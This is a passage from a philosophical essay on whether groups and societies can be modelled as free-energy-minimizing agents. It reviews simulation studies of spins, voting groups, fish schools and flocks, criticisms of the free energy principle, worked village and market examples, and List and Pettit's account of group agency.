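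Watching its partner helped the weak agent reach a target sooner, but it didn't noticeably lower the system's free energy, because both agents still went to their private targets about half the time. Giving up the private targets did lower it, and doing both lowered it most. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also found that agents who pursue their own goals don't necessarily improve the group's score.

The system's free energy in this study is the divergence between where the agents are and a bell curve centred on the shared target. Agents who want only the shared target therefore lower it. If the researchers had centred the curve on the private targets, goal alignment would have raised the free energy. The system also has no sensory or active states, so it has no surroundings to infer. The simulation is informative about how individual abilities affect a collective task, but the researchers chose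 the group-level model themselves.

Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, derived a group's model from its members' models instead. A spin glass is a physical model of many interacting two-way switches, called spins, each of which points up or down. In the simulated version, every spin is an active inference agent. It sees which way its neighbours point and assumes that they all reflect one hidden state, roughly the average of the neighbourhood. It infers this state and then sets its own direction by drawing at random from its belief, so an agent that is 80 percent sure of "up" points up 80 percent of the time. If Δ is the number of neighbours pointing up minus the number pointing down, the probability that the agent points up is

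P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γΔ)))

Here γ is how reliable the agent considers its neighbours to be, and ζ is its prior leaning towards "up". With γ = 0.5 and no leaning, an agent with two neighbours up and one down points up with probability 0.73. If all three are up, the probability is 0.95.

Physicists already had this formula. They use it to simulate spins that tend to lower the energy of the whole system:

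E = −J Σ σᵢσⱼ − Σ hᵢσᵢ

Each σ is +1 for up or −1 for down. The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours, J is the strength of their coupling, and h is an outside push on each spin. If γ equals J and ζ equals h, the agents behave exactly like the spins. Although each agent looks only at its neighbours, together they visit each arrangement of the whole group with a probability that depends on that arrangement's energy.

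Fixing the directions of some agents turns this into inference by the group. The others then sample from the posterior distribution over their own directions, given the fixed ones. Machine learning researchers call such a system a Boltzmann machine. The group has a model that no member has, since each agent's model covers only its own neighbourhood. But the group's model is about its own members. If the fixed agents were the households that can see the river, the rest of the village would be inferring one another's choices, and the model would include the weather only if somebody added it.

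The authors call the equivalence "very fragile" because it relies on three assumptions. Any two agents must consider each other equally reliable, whereas a pupil usually trusts a teacher more than the teacher trusts the pupil. Each agent must assume a single hidden state behind all its neighbours' directions, and the simple formula generally fails if the agent assumes a separate state for each neighbour. Finally, the agents must act one at a time.

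Timing matters even for two villagers who see only each other. With γ = 1 and no leaning, each copies the other's current choice with probability 0.88. If they take turns, they agree 88 percent of the time in the long run, as the energy formula predicts. If they choose at the same moment, they agree only half the time, which is no better than chance. When they disagree, each tends to copy the other, so they often swap choices and still disagree. Neither villager's model has changed, but the group now samples from a distribution with a different energy function. The group's model can't be worked out from the villagers' beliefs alone, because it also depends on when they choose.

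Heins and colleagues also say that the higher-level system isn't an active inference agent. It infers, but it doesn't choose actions to suit its preferences, so they call it "a passive agent". They conclude that their result conflicts with a claim they attribute to papers including *Answering Schrödinger's question* and *Variational ecology*, that groups of active inference agents always form larger active inference agents. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, though it doesn't show how often groups fail to form such agents.

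### Fitting a model to what a group does

Derivations like this work only for very simple agents. Waade and colleagues use a more general method from psychology, where researchers often estimate the model behind a person's choices. These researchers record what the person observes and does, write down a model with adjustable numbers, and find the values that best fit the record. Researchers can do the same for a group if its observations and actions are clear, a suitable model is available, and different values would lead to noticeably different behaviour.

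The simulated group repeatedly chose among three options. One option produced the preferred outcome with probability 0.8, and each of the others did so with probability 0.2. A messenger passed each outcome to the members, who then voted for an option. A spokesman chose an option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The researchers imposed the group's boundary by hand, with the messenger as the sensory state and the spokesman as the active state. They ran the simulation with 4, 8, 16 and 100 members. The members had accurate beliefs about the success rates from the start, so they had nothing to learn.

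The researchers estimated one number for the group, its action precision, which measures how consistently an agent picks the option it considers best. An agent with a precision of zero chooses at random. The method recovered known values well between 0 and 1 but not above 1, because very consistent agents all behave alike. Four experiments gave these results:

| Members and voting rule | Fitted precision of the group |
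|---|---|
| Identical members | Equal to the members' precision |
| Members with different precisions | Rises with the members' average, but less than proportionally |
| The option with the most votes always wins | Rises much faster than the members' average, especially in large groups |
| Members with conflicting preferences | Much lower |

The first result mainly confirms that the method works, since a group of identical voters should behave like one of them. The shortfall in the second may be partly an artefact of how the researchers drew the members' precisions. More of them fell below the average than above it, and the group may reflect the typical member more than the average.

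Majority voting has a larger effect. Suppose each member votes for the best option with probability 0.5 and for each of the other two with probability 0.25. Under the original rule, the group chooses the best option half the time, whatever its size. If the option with the most votes always wins, with ties settled at random, a group of 4 chooses the best option about 59 percent of the time. A group of 100 does so more than 99 percent of the time, which makes it far more consistent than any of its members.

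The result for conflicting preferences shows how a fitted model can mislead. Some members wanted the usual outcome and others didn't, so their votes partly cancelled out and the group's choices looked erratic. The fitted model assumed that the group wanted the usual outcome, so it misrepresented the members' disagreement as carelessness by the group. Waade and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an agent with no preferences would be indistinguishable from one with very low precision. Someone who fitted such a model to a parliament split over a war might wrongly conclude that the parliament wanted peace but pursued it inconsistently.

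These experiments give premise 4 some support, because under majority voting the group's precision comes from the voting rule and may be higher than any member's. The rest of the group's model, including the success rates, is copied from what the members already believed. The researchers didn't compare this model with other possible ones because they considered it standard and suited to the task. They also leave open whether the free energy under a group's model equals the sum of its members' free energies. It doesn't in the earlier example of the two villagers who read the same river.

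### Information that no member has

A group-level model would be more interesting if it concerned something in the outside world that no member could detect. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) looks for such a model in simulated schools of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. The simulation follows a 2013 model by Berdahl and colleagues. Each fish swims faster in brighter water, stays near its neighbours and lines up with them. It senses only the light where it is, so it can't tell in which direction the water gets darker, yet the school finds and follows a moving patch of shade. The fish on the darker side slow down while the others keep going, and because they all try to stay together, the school turns towards the dark, as a row of people holding hands turns towards whoever walks slowest.

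Differences in the fish's speeds give information about the darkness gradient, which is the direction and steepness with which the water darkens. If one fish is slower than another, the water probably gets darker along the line from the faster to the slower. Estimating how the light changes at right angles to that line requires a third fish off to one side. Heins divides the school into four overlapping patches, estimates the gradient in each, and pools the estimates into a posterior distribution over the gradient for the whole school, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. These fish have only rules for swimming and no beliefs, unlike the eight cells, which all had a plan of the finished shape.

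School sizes doubled from 4 to 256 fish, with 64 runs at each size. Heins scored the estimates by the cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one at the school's centre, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The average was 0.97 for schools of 64, which corresponds to an error of about 14 degrees, and 0.54 for schools of 256, or about 57 degrees. A large school covers water that darkens in different directions in different places, so a single gradient doesn't describe it well. Within the smaller patches, the average cosine stayed between 0.76 and 0.96 at every school size.

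As a check, Heins shuffled the recorded speeds among nearby fish in schools of 64, leaving their positions unchanged. The cosine fell from 0.97 to about 0.01, so the estimate depends on which fish are slow, not just on the school's shape or average speed.

The posterior is also too narrow in larger schools. If its variance were correct, the average ratio of the squared error to the predicted variance would be 1. Within patches, the ratio passed 1 at 32 fish and reached 2.98 at 128. Pooling the patches made this worse. In schools of 64, a region that should have contained the true gradient 95 percent of the time contained it only 47 percent of the time. This is partly due to the double counting that also misled the villagers, since the evidence from a fish in two overlapping patches is counted twice. But assigning each fish to just one patch raised the figure only to 53 percent. Fish that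 swim close together also sample nearly the same water, and the patches are pooled as if they all shared one gradient, which they do not.

In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) look for collective knowledge without writing down a group-level model. They simulate 100 birds on a ten-by-ten grid. Each bird is an active inference agent that faces one of four directions and infers its heading from its neighbours. A predator appears briefly at a random place at step 5, when the birds have barely begun to line up, and again at step 35, when they have formed a large flock. Birds near the predator panic and flee in random directions, and the panic spreads to their neighbours.

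The researchers measured synergy, the information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. Suppose two birds face the same way whenever the predator is in the north and different ways whenever it is in the south. An observer would have to see both birds to learn anything about where the predator is. Across 1,000 runs and all 4,950 pairs of birds, single birds' headings carried practically no information about which quarter of the grid the predator was in. Averaged over all pairs, synergy exceeded chance only for the second predator. Adjacent birds showed above-chance synergy for both predators, birds three or five cells apart only for the second, and birds seven cells apart for neither.

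This is evidence that the birds share information, but it is weaker evidence that the flock is an agent. To find the flock's boundary, Maisto and colleagues group the birds by how often they face the same way and treat those that fall between two groups as the Markov blanket. They typically set the threshold so that 10 to 20 percent of the birds qualify. This procedure finds a blanket of roughly that size whether or not those birds screen the inside from the outside. The synergy calculation doesn't use the boundary, since it covers every pair of birds on the grid. Maisto and colleagues say that the flock's generative model is "implicitly distributed" across the birds and their interactions, and that the flock may be a model without having one. Nobody can check that model's predictions until someone writes it down.

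### Whether the group acts on the information

Thermometers scattered across a field also carry joint information about where it gets warmer, but they have no model of the field. A school or a flock would differ from them if it used such information to decide what to do. In the flock, the birds flee at random, so information about where the predator is doesn't help them choose a direction. Maisto and colleagues report that the birds lost their alignment sooner after the second attack than after the first, although panic spread by the same rule both times. They suggest that information may spread more efficiently through a large flock. Another possible explanation is that the birds were still lining up when the first predator arrived, which would have hidden the start of the disruption.

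The evidence for the fish is better. Heins predicted a school's next heading by combining the inferred gradient with the school's previous direction. The predictions were better than chance, especially for small schools. Larger schools with normal social behaviour spent more of their time in the dark, and the predicted headings accounted for about 90 percent of the differences between school sizes. However, this figure comes from a line fitted to only seven sizes, and Heins had used the same runs to choose among 20 versions of the model. The paper recommends fresh simulations with everything held fixed.

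Even a perfect forecast would leave a doubt, because one can also predict where the school will go from the swimming rules without mentioning inference. In an appendix, Heins therefore proposes a stricter test, which we can write as

C(F(s)) ≈ B(C(s))

Here s is the complete physical state of the school, meaning every fish's position, direction and speed. F is what happens physically over the next moment, given the light. C is the coarse-graining used to read the school's belief off its physical state, and B is the change in belief that the proposed inference prescribes for the same light. One can let the fish swim and then read off the belief with C, or read off the belief first and then update it with B. If the school is carrying out the inference, both routes should lead to nearly the same belief, whatever the starting state and the light. The researcher has to fix C and B beforehand,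 because otherwise someone could choose a C that makes almost any system pass.

Heins hasn't carried out the test. One obstacle is that the calculated posterior includes information from earlier moments, and nobody has identified which physical feature of the school stores it.

In the village example, let C be the share of households that sow drought-resistant barley, and treat this share as the village's probability of a dry year. If the share starts at 0.25, the river model predicts that it should rise to 0.57 after one low reading and to 0.84 after a second, while a normal reading after the first low one should return it to 0.25. If the share instead rose only from 0.57 to 0.60 after the second low reading, the village would be responding to the river but not combining the evidence as the model requires.

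A village could pass this test without anyone doing the calculation. Suppose each household picks another at random and considers sowing the same barley. If the latest river reading favours that barley, the household adopts it with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.2. A household that decides against it picks again. The expected share of drought-resistant barley after one low reading is then

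(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.57

In a large village, the share after a second low reading will be close to 0.84. These values are exactly the posteriors from Bayes' rule. The proportions of each barley in the fields store the village's belief and serve as the prior for the next reading, so the households don't need to remember earlier readings.

### Evidence from human groups

Some evidence suggests that people follow a rule of this kind. In *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference*, Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2016) analysed a year of activity by 57,455 users of eToro, an online platform where people invest real money and can automatically copy one another's trades. In their model, a user considers copying a trader with a probability proportional to the number of people who already copy that trader, and is then more likely to commit if the trader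 has recently made money.

As the model predicts, good results attracted more new followers to traders who were already popular. The model fitted the data better than five alternatives, including some that relied too much on popularity and some that relied too much on performance. It fitted best when the chance of considering a trader was directly proportional to popularity, rather than to some power of it. The group's Bayesian updating depends on this proportionality. Results were similar in a second year of data, which the researchers had mostly set aside for checking, although the model's advantage over one based on popularity alone was smaller than in the first year.

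Krafft and colleagues prove that if everyone in a large population follows the rule, each trader's popularity comes to approximate the probability that they are the best one to copy. *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning* (Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule as a distributed algorithm that tracks a Bayesian posterior in the population's statistics.

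This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing a group-level model on a large number of real people, but it doesn't include the matching test. The researchers fitted the rule that individual users follow and derived the group's inference from it. They predicted only how many followers each trader gained and took the losses from the records, so they didn't show that actual popularity followed the posterior over time. The posterior also assumes that one trader is better than the rest, who do no better than chance. The study doesn't use the free energy principle. It has no Markov blanket around the users and no preferences that belong to them as a group.

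Within the free energy literature, *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) comes closest to looking for a group-level model. It says that a group can be modelled as "a single agent minimizing its collective free energy", and presents its work on human-AI pairs as "a concrete empirical instance" of inference at the group level. But a pair is the smallest possible group, and success with pairs wouldn't show that a village or a nation has a model.

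No published study appears to have fitted a free-energy model of the group as a whole to data from a real human community, firm or country. Suitable data may already exist, since a firm's order books and shipping records list much of what it observes and does. To apply Waade and colleagues' method, a researcher would have to specify what the firm expects and prefers, estimate the model from some months of records, and test whether it forecasts the remaining months better than a model of the employees' separate habits.

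## Whether the attribution explains or only redescribes

Without a study that fits such a model to a real society, the claim that societies minimize free energy rests mainly on premise 3, that we can describe anything with a Markov blanket and characteristic states in this way. The charge that this is mere redescription combines four objections:

- The principle covers too much, since stones and pendulums fit it as well as societies do.
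- Modellers can choose a society's model after seeing what the society did.
- Proponents mistake features of their models for features of societies.
- A group-level description predicts nothing that we couldn't predict from members' behaviour, their incentives or selection.

### Stones, pendulums and the power grid

*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) compares the free energy principle with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. It reports that critics mainly fault the free energy principle for being too general, whereas people see integrated information theory as too precise.

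The surface of a stone on the bed of the village's river separates its interior from the water, and the interior warms and cools as the water does. Anyone who measured the temperature inside the stone could therefore estimate the river's temperature. In the vocabulary of the principle, the stone's interior encodes a belief about the river. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) accept this kind of consequence in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*. They write that, on one reading of the principle, anything coupled to another thing models it in a "very trivial sense", and they suggest that "estimator" might be a better word than "belief". If a village models the weather only in this sense, then the stones in its fields model the weather too.

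In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) objects that the principle treats life as stability in the face of disturbance, which a pendulum also has. Her main example is the control centre of Britain's electricity network, which keeps the grid at 400 kilovolts. When demand rises, it can tell a power station in Wales to release water from a reservoir. The centre depends on its own success because it runs on electricity, but its wires and transistors survive a blackout, and it can start again once the power returns. A living cell that runs out of energy falls apart, because it has to keep rebuilding the parts that do its work.

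Nave argues that the principle can't express this difference. Its proponents must therefore either treat talk of goals as a convenient way of speaking or accept "mathematically-motivated animism", which attributes goals to everything. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), she also argues that the framework is inadequate for organisms because they are inherently unstable.

Societies resemble the cell in some ways and the control centre in others. Ditches silt up if nobody clears them, and a council lapses if nobody will serve on it. But a law book can lie in a drawer for decades and still be usable, and enthusiasts revived Cornish after its last native speakers had died. The principle applies in the same way to both kinds of thing, so we can't use it to decide which kind a society is.

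The best reply is that breadth is not a flaw in a general principle. Newton's law of gravitation covers stones as well as planets. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, compare the free energy principle to a general model of sexual reproduction. Such a model can be useful even though it contains nothing specific about wombats, and researchers can add the details of a particular species. Kirchhoff and his co-authors also point out that wide scope is not an argument against realism, the view that models aim to describe what the world is like. The wide scope shows only that the principle covers more than living things.

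Other critics say the principle covers too little. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, call Markov blankets "highly unusual" in living systems. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defends the principle but acknowledges that the steady-state version applies only to objects that interact sparsely or weakly with their environment.

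Both complaints can be right because they concern different versions. The strict version probably excludes most societies. A version loose enough to include every society also includes the stone, and premise 3 is then true of societies for a reason unrelated to what makes them societies.

### A prior for almost any behaviour

The comparison with gravitation also has a weakness. Once astronomers have measured the masses, positions and velocities of two bodies, Newton's law gives them one orbit. The free energy principle needs a generative model to yield a prediction, and nobody can measure a society's generative model the way astronomers measure a mass.

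Andrews (2021) discusses the complete class theorem in *The math is not the territory*. The theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, any procedure that makes decisions by reducing some measure of loss is the best possible procedure for someone with a suitable prior. So if we watch a system first and look for the prior afterwards, we can usually find one that makes its behaviour optimal.

In the village example, drought-resistant barley is worth sowing only if the probability of a dry year is above 0.7. With a prior of 0.25, a low river raises this probability to 0.57, so a perfectly Bayesian village should sow ordinary barley. If the village sows the drought-resistant kind instead, we can still count it as perfectly Bayesian by saying that its prior was really 0.4, which a low river raises to 0.73. If it sows that kind even when the river is normal, we can do the same with a prior of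 0.95, which a normal river lowers only to 0.83.

But no prior fits a village that sows drought-resistant barley after a normal river and ordinary barley after a low one, because a low river always makes a dry year more likely in this model. To make that village's choices optimal, we would have to change what the river indicates or what the village wants. How freely we can fit the model to behaviour therefore depends on how much of the model we leave open until we have seen the behaviour.

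A model can be testable and still be too easy to adjust. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with the Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter misses her daughter Persephone, who spends part of each year in the underworld. The myth implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false, since Australia has summer when Greece has winter. But a believer could easily add that Demeter sends the warmth south. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted is much harder to adjust, because a different tilt would also change the length of the days. A society's prior is as easy to adjust as the myth if the only evidence for it is the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

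Andrews responds by accepting that the principle is empty and separating a model's mathematical structure from its construal, the interpretation that connects the structure to something in the world. In 1910 Alfred Lotka published a pair of equations about chemical reactions. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had multiplied and their prey had declined when the First World War nearly stopped the fishing, and why the prey recovered once fishing resumed. It makes no sense to ask whether the equations themselves are true, only whether they fit the chemicals or the fish. In Andrews's view, the free energy principle is likewise a structure, and only the models built with it can explain anything.

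Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston largely agree. They write that trying to falsify the principle would be like trying to falsify calculus, and that the model of the specific system does "most of the heavy lifting".

Ramstead and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the free energy principle yields the best possible model given what we know. Their argument relies on the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for choosing the most spread-out probability distribution that fits the available information. Someone who knows only that a village plants on some day in April should give each of the 30 days a probability of 1/30. This is the best use of that information, but it doesn't explain why the village plants in April, and it is badly wrong if the village plants in May. Ramstead and colleagues accept that wrong constraints, such as the wrong month, give wrong results, and most of the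 work of modeling a society is finding the right ones.

Treating the principle as a modelling guide therefore answers the objection, but it also means that the principle is no evidence that a particular society has a model, just as the usefulness of calculus is no evidence for any particular theory of economics. Andrews criticizes the claim in *Answering Schrödinger's question* that the principle "explains" how living things persist. The same criticism applies to the paper's sentence about "cultural ensembles".

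### Features of the model and features of the society

A town's average household size can be 2.3 people even though no household has 2.3 people. Critics suspect that proponents of the free energy principle overlook this kind of difference when they give a society a prior in a model and then write as if the society itself had one. Andrews calls this reification, which means mistaking part of a model for part of the world.

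Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish inference with a model, in which scientists use a model to draw conclusions about a system, from inference within a model, in which the system itself physically carries out the inference. Scientists' success with the first kind doesn't establish that the system does the second.

van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues for instrumentalism about models under the principle, which means treating them as scientists' tools. The literature, he says, typically leaves it unclear whether organisms also use them. An instrumentalist historian could give the village a prior about droughts in order to predict its sowing, without claiming that the village has any such thing. Andrews finds the conclusion reasonable but the argument confused, because van Es treats a generative model as if it had to be a model in the same sense as a scientist's theory.

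Proponents have defended themselves in two ways. In the first, Ramstead and colleagues say that critics who accuse them of confusing the map with the territory commit a fallacy of their own. The scientist's model covers the whole system, including its surroundings. Within that model, some states of the system track what lies outside it, and so behave "as if" they were a map. For example, a historian might model both the rainfall and the share of fields sown with drought-resistant barley, and find that in the model this share follows the probability of a dry year. She can say that the share tracks this probability without confusing her model with the farming it describes.

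They add that nobody has to assume the system literally performs inference. They also admit that people can mistake their own scientific model for the true one, and they compare this to hallucinations and delusions. This answer defends careful users of the principle, but only by limiting the claim to how the system behaves, as if it performed inference. Premise 4 requires a model that belongs to the country, and behaving as if it had a belief doesn't give the country such a model.

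Kirchhoff and colleagues defend a stronger position, arguing that critics commit a "literalist fallacy" when they conclude that a model is merely a tool because it isn't literally true. Physicists use frictionless planes to study real slopes. They also use Sadi Carnot's imagined heat engine to calculate the maximum efficiency of real engines, though no real engine is perfectly reversible as his is. A good model can combine real things, such as neurons, with abstractions, such as variational free energy.

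Hohwy argues that a brain can literally approximate Bayesian inference without calculating with probabilities. A village could do this too, as when households copy one another's barley and the fields end up with the right proportions.

Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude that realism is a "live and tenable option". They are right that idealization doesn't rule realism out, but that doesn't support realism about any particular society. We trust the frictionless plane because we can add friction back and predict more accurately how real balls move. Nobody has yet done the equivalent for a society's free energy.

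Matching numbers wouldn't be enough either. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) notes that surprise can equal optimized variational free energy even if no physical system is performing Bayesian inference. To justify the claim that a town really has beliefs, researchers would need something like the matching test that Heins proposes for fish schools. Ramstead and colleagues mention a similar standard for saying that a physical process carries out a computation.

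### A market after a flood

Even a realistic group-level model might be unnecessary if we can already predict everything from the members. Suppose a flood destroys a town's market of 100 stalls. In the old square, 20 stalls are open after one month, 50 after two months, and all 100 after three.

One explanation starts with the traders. Twenty of them have no other income and reopen as soon as the mud is gone. Another 30 reopen when they see 20 stalls trading, because that is enough to attract customers. The last 50 are more cautious and wait until they see 50 stalls open. They all return to the old square because their customers are used to going there. An economist could check this account by asking the traders what they were waiting for.

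For the town-level explanation, suppose that the market averaged 100 stalls over the previous ten years, with a standard deviation of 10. We give the town a model in which the number of stalls follows a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. An empty square is then extremely surprising, and the town acts to bring about what its model predicts. The last column shows how much more surprising each market is than one with 100 stalls.

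| Months after the flood | Stalls open | Extra surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 32 |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |

We calculated surprise from the number of stalls, so the last column adds no new information about the recovery, even though surprise falls every month as the theory predicts. We could also have told a similar story about any other outcome. If the traders had moved uphill, we could have given the town a preference for dry ground. If the market had never reopened, we could have said that the town had come to expect supermarkets.

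We can get a prediction by assuming that the town moves down the slope of its surprise. If x is the number of stalls, this gives

dx/dt = k(100 − x) / 10²

where k sets the speed. The market then closes a fixed share of the remaining gap in each period, much as a cup of coffee cools towards the temperature of the room. Someone who had never heard of free energy could write down the same equation for anything that returns to its average. It also gets this recovery wrong, because it implies that the market recovers fastest at the start. The town actually gained 20 stalls in the first month, 30 in the second and 50 in the third, as the traders' account predicts.

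Selection is another rival explanation. Towns that didn't restore their markets may have lost people to towns that did. A historian who studies only the surviving market towns would then find that they usually restored their markets, whether or not any of them had a model.

Suppose the town-level model includes a hidden cause, the type of river. A quiet river floods with probability 0.02 in any year, and a dangerous one with probability 0.2. The prior probability that the river is dangerous is 0.1, and moving the market uphill is worth the cost only if this probability rises above 0.7. One flood raises it only to 0.53, so the town should rebuild in the old square, as it did.

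Each year without a flood then lowers the probability, and a second flood raises it again. If the second flood comes after seven quiet years, the probability reaches 0.73 and the market should move, but after eight it reaches only 0.69 and the market should stay. A realistic version would make the switch gradual but would still predict that towns are more likely to rebuild on the same spot when floods are further apart. We can't get this prediction from the bell curve or from the traders' wish to see other stalls open.

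### When the town-level account would be more than a paraphrase

The town-level model can count as an explanation only if researchers fix its parameters in advance. River records could supply the two flood probabilities, and building costs could supply the threshold of 0.7. Researchers might estimate the prior from an earlier decision, such as where the town built a school after the first flood, and apply it unchanged to the market. If a second flood came after three quiet years and the market stayed where it was, the model would have failed. Lowering the prior to 0.04 afterwards would make staying optimal, but the model would then only redescribe the town's decision.

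The model should also correctly predict what happens when somebody intervenes. *System-level nonequivalence* calls for interventions and distinguishing predictions in research on waking and sleeping brains, and the same approach works for the market.

Suppose that after the flood the council had hired ten of the 20 most determined traders for repair work. On the trader-level account, only ten stalls would have opened in the first month, and the market would have stayed at ten because the other traders would not have seen 20 stalls open. If the town as a whole acts to restore its usual market, something should make up for the missing traders. For example, the market office might recruit newcomers from the next valley. A market stuck at ten would suggest that the town-level account had only summarized what those particular traders did. Researchers could not stage such a test, but they could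 look for towns where the traders who would have returned first were missing for some unrelated reason.

A different intervention could test the model of the river. If residents remember the first flood and each work out roughly how dangerous the river is, their own beliefs explain why the market moves, and premise 4 gets no support. But if most residents arrived after the flood, and the town's only record of it is in its building rules and insurance prices, researchers could compare towns that kept such rules with similar towns that dropped them for unrelated reasons.

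Defenders of the member-level account can always add more detail. If the market recovered without the ten traders, an economist could add the clerk at the market office, whose salary depends on the stallholders' fees, and the member-level account would then predict the recovery too. A town consists of people and the things they use, so some member-level account should always be possible in principle. The town-level model therefore has to be more accurate or simpler than the member-level one.

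Accuracy is easy to compare because surprise can also score forecasts. Suppose we use two accounts to forecast whether the markets in ten flooded towns will move. If one assigns a probability of 0.8 to each actual outcome and the other assigns 0.7, their total surprises are 2.2 and 3.6, so the first account is more accurate.

Even with equal scores, the town-level model could be useful because it needs only four numbers, while the traders' account requires knowing what each of 100 people is waiting for. A relief agency responsible for 40 towns can't interview 4,000 traders. The case would be stronger if the same model worked in towns that restore their markets in different ways, such as through a market office in one and family loans in another. We can predict the pressure in a tyre from its temperature and volume without following the molecules, and the prediction is useful even though the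 gas consists only of molecules.

The model also has to outperform simpler rules about towns. The rule "move the market if two floods come no more than eight years apart" uses one number instead of four and gives the same answer for the first two floods. If floods keep coming every ten years, the simple rule leaves the market by the river for good. In the model, the probability of a dangerous river rises to 0.64 after the second flood and 0.74 after the third, when the market should move. If towns with this history tended to move their markets after the third flood, that would be much better evidence for a town-level model than any number of markets that simply reopened.

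## What a group needs to count as an agent

If researchers compared many flooded towns and found that a town-level model forecast the towns' decisions best, even where no resident had such a model, that would be good evidence for premise 4. Premise 5 adds that having its own model makes a society an agent, which doesn't automatically follow. A weather service's computer contains an excellent model of the weather, but it has no preference for rain or sunshine and does nothing to bring about either.

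### Pendulums, pebbles and feuds

Kirchhoff and colleagues start by allowing that anything with a Markov blanket can be thought of as "some rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'", since it seems to be gathering evidence for its own existence. They point out that this includes two pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam. Each clock shakes the beam slightly, and eventually the two swing in step. Anyone who knows how one clock is moving can then work out how the other is moving, so in this limited sense each clock infers the other's motion through the beam. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this mere active inference, because a pendulum can only respond to the beam it hangs from.

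In adaptive active inference, by contrast, a system can change how it relates to its surroundings. Their example is an animal that can't swim and comes to a riverbank. It can't safely wait to find out what the water is like, so it must predict the results of actions it hasn't taken. On their account, only systems that do this are autonomous.

A group of autonomous animals isn't necessarily an autonomous system. Kirchhoff and colleagues hold that we can speak of a blanket around a whole ensemble only if the collective pattern acts back on the members and the whole minimizes free energy. The village's planting date does act back on the households, since a household that would rather plant in May has to plant in April if the ditches are open only then. But Kirchhoff and colleagues don't show that wholes of this kind form by themselves, and leave that to separate simulations.

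van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, look for a sharper line between living things and pebbles. They define autonomy by two conditions from enactivism, a school in the philosophy of mind that starts from how living things maintain themselves. One is operational closure, which means that a system's processes form a network in which each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. The other is precariousness, which means that the processes would run down without this support. In a cell, metabolism produces the membrane, the membrane lets the cell regulate what enters and leaves, and this exchange feeds the metabolism. In a river, the current carries a pebble along and other stones wear it smooth, but nothing that happens to the pebble keeps the current going.

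Adding more blankets doesn't capture this difference, because every pebble on a shingle beach has a blanket, and so does the beach. Van Es and Kirchhoff therefore try to express closure as tight coupling among a system's parts. This works only partly, because coupling is mutual, while one process can enable another without getting anything back from it directly. Coupled systems can also disrupt each other. Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the free energy principle can reproduce only "a limited version of autonomy".

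We can also apply the two conditions to groups without using the principle. A firm meets them because its sales pay its wages, the wages keep its staff, and the staff make what it sells. If any of these stopped for long, the firm would close. But a feud between two families also meets the conditions. Each family's raids provoke the other's, and all the raids would stop if either family gave up. The feud even produces a boundary, as members of the two families stop marrying each other. Yet the feud itself does not believe or want anything, so a group can sustain itself without being an agent in any ordinary sense.

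### Planning by expected free energy

The feud lacks any comparison of possible futures. In active inference, an agent compares possible futures using expected free energy, which accounts for both its preferences and its uncertainty.

Suppose a shop has 60 sacks of salt, sells ten a week, and has a rule to order more when its stock falls to 30. The only road to the shop will close in two weeks and stay closed for eight. If the shop follows its rule, it will order in three weeks, when nobody can deliver, and it will have no salt from the end of the sixth week until at least the end of the tenth.

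Now suppose that the shop plans ahead and that its preferences assign a probability of 0.95 to having salt on the shelves in the eighth week and 0.05 to having none. If it waits, it will almost certainly have none, so the divergence between the predicted and preferred results is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. If it orders now, it predicts only a 10 percent chance of empty shelves, and the divergence is about 0.02. If the two plans leave the same uncertainty, ordering now has the lower expected free energy.

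Nothing in the stockroom has changed, so the standing rule gives no reason to act. This suggests that researchers can test for planning by looking for cases where an action's likely results changed but its usual triggers did not. A group that acts only on those triggers will carry on as before.

Even a group that passes may owe its success to one member. If the owner works everything out herself, she is the planner and the shop only carries out her decision. There is a stronger case that the shop plans if one office forecasts sales, another finds out about the road, and a fixed procedure combines their reports into an order that nobody had worked out alone. Neither Heins and colleagues' spins nor Waade and colleagues' voting group planned in this way.

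### Representations, goals and consistency

Philosophers have also developed accounts of group agency that have nothing to do with free energy. The most influential is by Christian List and Philip Pettit. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that some groups really are agents, over and above the individuals who belong to them. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they require three things of any agent:

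- It has representational states, which depict how things are in its environment.
- It has motivational states, which specify how things should be.
- It can process these states and intervene when its environment doesn't match its goals.

A thermostat arguably meets all three in a minimal way, so it matters a lot how well a system meets them. Moen explains in *Redundant Group Agency* that List and Pettit also expect an agent to be rational. Its beliefs should generally be true, its beliefs and desires should be consistent with one another, and somebody must be able to act on them. None of this requires a mysterious group spirit, because the members' attitudes fully determine the group's attitudes, though sometimes indirectly.

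This standard is much more demanding than having a Markov blanket, and most societies don't obviously meet it. On List and Pettit's account, group agents usually form when people jointly intend to form a group around a shared goal. People found firms and political parties this way, but they don't join a culture by agreeing to its aims.

### The discursive dilemma

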